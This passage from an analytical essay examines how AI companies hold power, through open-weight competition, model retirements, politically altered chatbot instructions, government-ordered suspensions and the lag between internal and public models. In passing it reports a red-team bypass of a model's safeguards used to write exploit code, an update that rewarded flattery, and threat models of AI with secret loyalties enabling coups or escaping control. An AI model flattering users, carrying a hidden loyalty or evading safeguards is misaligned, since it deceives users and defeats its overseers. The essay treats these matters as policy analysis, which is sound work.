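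Nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), citing an earlier report by Hugging Face, says that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones. Two exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new models of all sizes in those months, more than anyone else. But they optimised many of these for their own chips, and AMD released no original model with more than 100 billion weights.

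Download counts overstate this competition. In the same Hugging Face figures, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads of models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Most of the small models do narrow jobs such as sorting or searching text and don't compete with ChatGPT. But one download by a hosting company can serve millions of people.

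### American companies on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. The investigation found that these models were already widely used across the economy. It also found that they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

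IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

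The chairmen fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models could take years once they are established. The chairmen compare them to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing from American telephone networks. DoorDash estimated that one of its models, embedded in a larger system, could take six months to replace. The chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". OpenAI's argument about rails concerns the same kind of dependence, but from the supplier's side.

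The comparison with Huawei only partly works. Alibaba can't raise Airbnb's price or cut it off, because Airbnb has the weights and runs them on American servers. A sudden order to stop using the model would most likely come from Congress. But Alibaba chose how to train the model, and a slant or hidden flaw from that training could survive Airbnb's customisation unnoticed. Airbnb also depends on Alibaba, or a similar developer, for the next version. The chairmen report that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

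### Who limits OpenAI's power

Open weights restrain OpenAI mainly by limiting how much it can charge and how badly it can treat customers before they leave. Suppose a company uses a model for jobs worth $10 each when they succeed. OpenAI's model succeeds 80% of the time, so an attempt is worth $8 on average, and without an alternative OpenAI could charge almost that much. Suppose an open model succeeds 70% of the time and costs 50 cents an attempt. It leaves the customer $6.50 better off per attempt, so OpenAI can't charge more than $1.50. If the open model can't do the job, OpenAI can charge nearly $8 again.

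A hosted rival such as Google holds prices down in the same way, but Google can raise its price or retire its model. The maker of an open-weight model can try this too. DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla. But other hosts may go on selling any version whose weights are already public, at the cost of running it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a growing fear that open models will turn AI into a commodity, which they say would be disastrous for the leading companies' profits.

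Most of the limit that downloadable models place on AI companies' power comes from OpenAI's rivals. When gpt-oss came out, Alibaba had already released a better model, and the open models now close to the frontier are mostly from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's contribution is small but permanent, because nobody can take away the two capable models it released in 2025. It also signed a letter defending its competitors when it could have stayed silent, as Anthropic did at first.

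OpenAI may have contributed more by accident. The House chairmen say that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, and that federal investigators found major developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of American models. If so, wide access to hosted models helped limit the power of the companies that sell them, because a company that sells answers to hundreds of millions of people can't easily stop competitors from learning from those answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to build competing models. Outsiders can't easily establish how much of the progress comes from distillation, and Chinese laboratories have also published plenty of original research.

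Downloaded models are therefore a less secure limit on AI companies' power than their permanence suggests. If China stopped sharing its best models abroad and American companies managed to stop distillation, Airbnb could keep the Qwen models it has, but within a year or so they might be too old to give OpenAI much reason to lower its prices.

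## Who sets the terms of access and who can overrule the company

Most people who use OpenAI's models will never download and run one themselves. They use whatever models the company offers at the time, on whatever terms it sets. Critics conclude that OpenAI keeps control, and its decisions since 2025 show to what extent they are right.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the harm in time. They must also answer for it if they fail to act. Being able to warn, audit or publish a report isn't enough by their standard.

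### The removal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use the older models through the API.

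OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to replace a confusing menu of models by choosing a suitable one for each question. Many users were furious. The next day Altman announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers, and by 12 August everyone who paid had it back. People on the free plan did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him as calling it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

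*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 #keep4o posts from those days. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o as a tool, often for work, and 27% described an attachment to it, in some cases as a friend. Lai argues that OpenAI turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights by taking the choice away. The data show only that language about losing the choice and language about rights tended to appear together. The posts came from 381 accounts, when about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, so they are weak evidence of what most users wanted.

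The protest kept GPT-4o available for another six months, but subscribers who chose it might still get answers from another model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of an emotional or sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days may not count as "plenty of notice". Anthropic had given users about two months when it retired its Claude 3 models the previous summer, and Platformer had argued for at least several months. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and newer models now offered the warmth that people had missed. The percentage is a little misleading, because only paying users could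 choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 pays, about 2% of paying users chose it each day, which is still a small share.

This time the campaign failed. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to the end of March and concluded that a newer version of a model does not necessarily replace the old one for its users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business customers until 3 April to stop using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots. Developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through the API, but Wu notes that the latest fixed version dated from November 2024. Four days after the removal, OpenAI also withdrew the API version that matched the later ChatGPT model. On 11 March, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the models it had made friendlier in response to the protests, from ChatGPT.

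OpenAI had respectable reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Running a little-used model takes up chips and staff time. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and a company shouldn't keep selling a product that harms some customers just because others love it. But OpenAI weighed these reasons itself, and its users could delay the decision but not block it.

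### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI had also changed GPT-4o without announcing it beforehand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In this kind of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several measures, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the company's main measure and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' clicks count for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. OpenAI did not publish the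 actual weights, but it believed the clicks and other changes had together weakened the measure that had limited flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

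Users could not refuse the update or go back to the old version themselves. They could only complain or stop using ChatGPT. Still, this is roughly how iterative deployment is supposed to work. OpenAI discovered the problem after release and was able to fix it within days because it hosted every copy of the model.

The episode also weakens the case for letting users steer models directly. Thumbs-up ratings are a crude kind of vote, and they probably helped push the model towards flattering answers. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, and to announce even subtle updates, but users have no way to enforce either promise.

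### Who may have an account

OpenAI does not offer its services in some countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Many Chinese developers had been using its API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI gave them about two weeks' notice that it would block traffic from unsupported countries, starting on 9 July. Chinese AI companies quickly offered them free use of their own models and help with switching, so the developers lost OpenAI's models but could still get others.

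OpenAI's identity and age checks have sensible purposes, but the company also decides what counts as passing them. In April 2025 it began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through the API. The document had to come from a supported country and could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it wanted to stop a small minority of developers from misusing its models. In ChatGPT, it now uses software to estimate which users are under 18 and restricts their accounts. An adult whom the software misjudges has to prove their age to lift the restrictions.

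When OpenAI closes an account, it also decides whom to tell. In February 2026 a gunman carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, reports that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations months earlier and banned the account, but had not alerted the police. Altman apologised to the town the day before he published *Our principles*. A duty to report such conversations might have helped, but it would also mean more surveillance of other users. A legislature would normally make this kind of choice, but OpenAI made it privately.

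### What an owner can do to the answers

The clearest example of an owner changing a chatbot's political answers is Grok, which Elon Musk's xAI runs on his social network, X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic.

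Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, make it harder for staff to change them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI had blamed another unauthorised change for an incident in February.

In July, when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk, its owner, openly said he would "fix that by morning", and according to WBUR (2025) the answer changed to "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok also received new instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased.

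The *New York Times* tested the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under instructions that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025). An owner can therefore quickly change a chatbot's politics by changing its instructions, but not always in the direction he wants.

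Publishing the instructions helped outsiders detect the changes. It would help less if a company altered the training instead, because nobody can identify a political slant by reading the weights. The case shows that a host can make changes like these for political reasons and that users may find out only if a journalist checks, though it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. On the republican view, a host's ability to make such changes is a form of domination, even if the host never uses it.

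### Leaving for a rival

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. GPT-4o's users mostly tried voice. Exit looks more promising, because by late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling models of broadly similar ability, and xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies offered others. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* observed in the spring that no app still had a majority of the American market and that trying a rival cost almost nothing.

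OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that February was a test. A boycott called QuitGPT was already under way, after filings showed that Brockman had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. On 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes the deal's limits as similar to Anthropic's.

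*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on the Saturday as on the Friday. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and on the Monday it passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time.

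The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Part of that drop was probably the usual weekend dip, since the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude.

FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports a claim by QuitGPT, the boycott's organiser, that more than 2.5 million people had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

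Subscribers matter more to OpenAI's income. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reports an earlier, unverified claim that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their $20-a-month subscriptions. If they all did, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year, less than 1% of the $25 billion in annualised revenue it had last reported, according to Platformer. A boycott can embarrass OpenAI and a growing rival can worry it, but this boycott was too small to make the company change course.

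Perhaps most users didn't mind the Pentagon deal, in which case their staying doesn't show whether they were able to leave. The best evidence that people can move easily is a late 2025 survey of 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026). It found that 82% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months and 53% had used three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible. But they found their respondents mainly through technology forums and professional networks, whose members are more likely than most people to try several chatbots. Having a second account also doesn't show that a person could give up the first.

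A chatbot becomes harder to leave as it collects more information about its user. ChatGPT can store details from past conversations, and someone who has spent two years telling it about their business or health would have to start again elsewhere. Companies can make switching easier. Users can export their ChatGPT conversations, and Lee notes that Claude users had recently gained a way to import memories. Switching takes more work if an assistant also reads someone's email, manages their calendar and pays their bills, because they have to set up each connection again and decide whether to trust the new company with it.

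Even a moderate switching cost gives a supplier some room to raise prices. Suppose the farming-town clinic's programmer would need 40 hours, at $60 an hour, to move the clinic's letters to an equally good model. The switch would cost $2,400, or $100 a month over two years. The present supplier could therefore charge nearly $100 a month more than its rival without giving the clinic a reason to leave. If a standard format cut the work to four hours, the supplier could charge only about $10 a month more.

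Competition helps less when someone wants a particular model. No rival sold GPT-4o, so people who liked it could leave OpenAI but couldn't use the model elsewhere, as they could have if its weights had been open.

### Asking the public

OpenAI has asked the public how its models should behave. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design and test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tried methods such as video discussions between strangers and software that looks for points of agreement. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it, at least for now.

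In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a more direct exercise. It asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and decided against others. The participants had some influence, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. There is no sign that it consulted a similar panel about removing GPT-4o.

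A company can bind itself to its users' votes, although the best-known attempt went badly. In 2009 Facebook promised to follow user votes on policy changes if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on several changes, including abolishing the voting system. About 88% of voters opposed them, but only about 670,000 of roughly a billion users had voted, so Facebook went ahead and ended the voting. Most people don't want to spend time on a technology company's policies. A panel chosen by lot, which Seger and colleagues favour, avoids the problem of low turnout, but it would restrain OpenAI only if the company had to follow its decisions.

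Outside experts may soon see more of what OpenAI does. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Altman followed Amodei in promising independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Such evaluators might well have caught the flattering update. Under the present arrangements, they can ask questions, warn and publish, but they can't stop a release.

### OpenAI and the lawmakers

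Governments can do what users and evaluators can't, because a company has to obey the law. Shortly before he promised democratic decisions in *Our principles*, Altman had written in his blog post after the attack on his home that it was important "that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies". Platformer set these words beside OpenAI's record and concluded that the company had fought regulation "at every turn". (Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

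| Measure | What it does or would do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulates AI according to risk, with separate duties for makers of general-purpose models | Lobbied to weaken it |
| California's SB 1047 | Would have set safety standards for developers of the most powerful models | Lobbied against it |
| California's SB 53 | Makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Had a subpoena served on an advocate of the bill at home |
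| Illinois liability bill | Would shield developers that publish safety reports from liability for serious harm, unless they caused it recklessly or intentionally | Backed it |

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53. OpenAI had asked him to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European arrangements instead. OpenAI also subpoenaed a small charity, and a deputy delivered the subpoena. It was part of an inquiry into whether Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was directing or influencing the company's critics. A company in a lawsuit may ask for evidence, but a visit from a deputy could easily make a small charity hesitate to campaign again.

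"At every turn" is too strong. OpenAI supported a Californian bill on labelling AI-generated images in 2024 and signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Lobbying is a normal part of democratic politics, and reasonable people opposed SB 1047, including several members of Congress from California. The Illinois bill is harder to defend on those grounds. If a company can cause serious harm through ordinary carelessness without being liable, people lose one of the few ways to hold it to account without its permission.

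OpenAI then shifted, at least on paper, toward supporting regulation. Its public policy agenda of 3 June 2026 supports SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and another Illinois bill, SB 315, which would require developers to report on catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI (2026) also wants Congress to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models.

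The agenda does not go as far as asking for CAISI to have the power to block a release. It also says that once a comprehensive federal framework exists, federal law should override state laws on the same safety risks. That could make sense, because AI is used across state lines and 50 different sets of rules would be a nuisance. But if Congress passed a weak law, states could no longer pass stronger ones. Whether OpenAI's proposal would increase democratic control depends mostly on what the federal law requires, and OpenAI will also lobby on those requirements.

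OpenAI's leaders also spend money on politics. Besides giving to MAGA Inc., Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes state-by-state regulation of AI. One of the group's early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI now endorses that law, even though its president helped fund the effort to defeat Bores. The donations were personal, and Brockman has the same right to make them as anyone else, but few ChatGPT users could give as much.

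### When the state decided

In June 2026 the US government overruled an AI company in a single evening. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received an order barring foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

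Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. Fable stopped at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived. The error message suggested using an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Customers could therefore keep working by switching to a weaker model or another company's.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which nobody could switch off. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but outside experts also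 objected. Steptoe cites an open letter in which security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, said the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models for testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the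 power to reimpose the restrictions.

OpenAI faced the same pressure. At the government's request, it initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". A company's control over access therefore depends on the government's consent, a point missing from the simplest version of the critics' case.

The order didn't give the public much more say, though. Voters had elected the administration, but Congress had not debated a rule for withdrawing models, and the government did not publish its evidence. Bove notes that Anthropic had already angered the administration by refusing some of the Pentagon's demands. There is no evidence that this caused the order, but it is difficult to rule out without published reasons.

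Italy had handled a similar case more openly in 2023. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in the country. The authority then published its conditions. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and Italians had ChatGPT back within a month. Italian users had no more say in the interruption than Fable's users did, but they could read what the authority wanted and why.

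Anthropic now wants the rules written into law and applied equally to every frontier developer. An American law would solve only part of the problem for customers outside the United States, because they can't vote for the government that suspended Fable. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it showed why the EU needed its own AI.

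## How far public models lag behind what the company keeps

People outside an AI company can use, test or regulate only the models they know about. Staff at the leading companies may use new models for weeks or months before release, and some internal models never go on sale. If everyone has last year's model and one company has next year's, everyone can do more than before, but the company can still find flaws in its customers' software, write better programs than they can and develop new models faster than its rivals. Giving everyone the older model may do little to balance the company's power if it does its most valuable work with the newer one.

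### From a better model to a growing lead

The worry, step by step, is this:

1. A company trains a model that is better than anything on sale.
2. Its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and check results, so they finish the next model sooner.
3. The next model is even better at research, and the company puts that one to work too.
4. The public gets each model after a delay, and the faster research goes, the more the company achieves during the delay.
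5. The company, or a few people inside it, can use abilities that nobody else has to make money, gain political influence or stay ahead of rivals and regulators.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company already delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up its work. Anthropic thinks that, with enough compute, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. It adds that this hasn't happened yet and is not inevitable. In October, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned share sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it warns investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

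Researchers disagree about how much AI has contributed so far to faster research at Anthropic. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because a company has good reason to give faster researchers more computing power, which also speeds up their work.

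Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. If AI quadruples the labour and the compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If both quadruple, it becomes four times as fast. A company with brilliant AI researchers but too few chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. On this view, a company's ability to pull ahead depends heavily on how much compute it keeps for research.

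As with open models, the gap in ability can grow even if the delay stays the same. If research speeds up fourfold, a three-month delay covers what used to be a year of progress, for rivals and the public alike. The leader gets more months ahead of a rival only if it has something the rival lacks, such as more chips or a secret research method.

### Sharing the models or sharing the facts

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue for the most extreme version of the danger, that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials to go along with it, but political and military leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty that safety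 tests fail to detect. Senior people in a company or government could also gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee the leading projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

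Sharing the models would reduce the danger of exclusive access, because a plotter has less of an advantage if the courts, the opposition and rival companies have equally good AI. It would not remove a model's secret loyalty to its maker, which would do more harm if everyone relied on that model. The proposal also differs from OpenAI's. A few dozen independent organisations with the newest model might be enough to check one another, even if a billion people with an older model would not be.

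*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses more on how little outsiders know about companies' internal use of AI. Apollo's researchers worry most that a company will lose control of a badly aligned system doing AI research, or will accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. They recommend extending companies' safety policies to internal use, setting rules for who may use the systems and for what, and giving information about the systems to selected outsiders, such as governments. Sharing this information asks less of a company than sharing the model, and a regulator can still learn from it what the model is able to do.

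A company can currently avoid a good deal of scrutiny by not releasing a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most legal duties begin at release and that companies have to disclose very little about internal use. California's SB 53 is a partial exception, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Customers and journalists discover problems in public products, and the company often fixes them. Outsiders can't do this for an internal model, although the decisions a company makes with it affect what the public gets later.

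### What the companies found in late 2026

Some of the clearest signs of what internal models can do came from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly a standard logic puzzle becomes harder as it grows. In its paper, Anthropic credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model that worked without human input. On 23 November the two companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. It implies that calculating the permanent of a table of numbers takes vastly more arithmetic than calculating the determinant, a similar-looking quantity.

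The companies published these proofs in a form that a computer can check, so mathematicians everywhere got the results even if they couldn't use the model that found them. But the companies chose which problems to solve. It is also hard to tell from these results how far public models lag behind, because a company can use far more compute on a single question than a customer would. A public model given the same amount of compute might have done nearly as well.

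On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not disclose the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new federal standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

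The public had already received confusing warnings. On 2 December three federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

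The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the "private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. On the day of the companies' joint statement, Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether their findings affected the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, so outsiders had to guess. Anyone who knew could have made money from it, though there is no sign that anyone did.

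The companies reply that this is responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw first tells the people who can repair it and publishes the details later. As with Mythos, the aim is to give defenders a head start. They need a long one because replacing the encryption in banks, phones and hospitals takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies are also replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

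This is a good reason to withhold the methods. A company that wanted secret power over other people's communications would also have kept its discovery quiet. But under ordinary responsible disclosure, the finder tells the maker which product is faulty and often sets a deadline for publishing, commonly 90 days. Here the public hasn't been told which algorithm is affected or when the details will be published. A hospital can still start moving to the new standards, but it can't tell which of its systems to move first. The NSA's role is awkward too, because it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it could use a weakness that other countries haven't yet fixed.

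In the same statement, the companies promised stronger safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The gap in this area may therefore remain for most customers even after the models go on sale, as it did when Anthropic gave only selected partners the less restricted version of Fable.

### Staff first, then the public

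OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model contained. When its own staff start to use the model, the company tests whether it is aligned and monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to guard against misuse by the public. A model must pass one review before staff use it and another before release.

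Giving employees a new model before the public is sensible because a few thousand employees are easier to monitor than a billion customers, and they can report a fault before it affects anyone else. But it also means that OpenAI's researchers can use each new model to work on the next one before the public has tried it.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that companies release models that could nearly automate AI research before using them for that research. If an AI that does most of a company's research has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can shape its successors before anyone outside the company knows there is a problem. Checking the successors just before release may then be too late. A long delay also leaves governments and the public less prepared for what AI can do.

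The post makes this case tentatively and acknowledges serious drawbacks. Rivals could use a released model to speed up their own research, or train their models on its answers, so everyone would move faster and the leader would have less time for safety work. Delaying release also probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term. According to the post, the benefits of early release would probably outweigh this on most views, except for people who care mainly about misuse over the next few weeks or months. Someone who expects a model to help make a pathogen soon would reasonably want to delay its release.

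The post argues that sharing a model only with selected partners, an obvious compromise, misses most of the benefits of a public release. Davidson and colleagues put more faith in limited sharing because their goal is to prevent a coup, and other powerful organisations may be able to do that if they have the model. The post also aims for ordinary people to understand how fast AI is advancing, which is hard to achieve without letting them try it.

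OpenAI's June plan shows this tension, since its goals include both a personal AGI for everyone and an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. They want an automated researcher partly for safety, because alignment is a hard research problem and they think people will need AI's help to solve it in time.

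The personal AGI and the automated researcher could be the same model and still give their users very different amounts of power. In October 2025, Altman had set an earlier target of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and said it would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, which is more than anyone's personal AGI will have.

### An invented example: dividing a million chips

If a company keeps a share r of its chips for research and divides the rest equally among N users, each user gets (1 − r)/N of the total. If it has a million chips, keeps half, and has 100 million users, each user gets 1/200 of a chip. This is equivalent to a whole chip for about seven minutes a day, while the research department has 500,000 chips all day.

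If the number of users doubles, each user gets half as much computing power while the research department keeps the same amount, so each user becomes weaker compared with the company. Giving users a larger share of the chips would do little to close this gap. With the original 100 million users, if the company kept only 10% of its chips, each user would get 80% more than before, but the company's share would still be about 11 million times as large as any one user's.

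These ratios are less worrying than they look. Every large supplier has far more resources than each of its customers, and in this example the users together have as much compute as the research department. But they can't easily combine it, because they are using it for separate tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord or doing homework. A user's share of the compute can also shrink while the amount they get grows. If the company triples its chips and gains 50% more users, each user gets twice as much compute as before.

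Users may want the company to keep a large share of its chips for research. If research causes much of the yearly fall in prices that Altman describes, users would lose more from stopping it than they would gain from having all the chips today, but only if the company sells them the results reasonably soon.

### How the real companies divide their compute

Using press reports about the companies' finances, Epoch AI has made estimates that give a rough idea of r:

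| Company and year | Research and training | Serving users | Share kept for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

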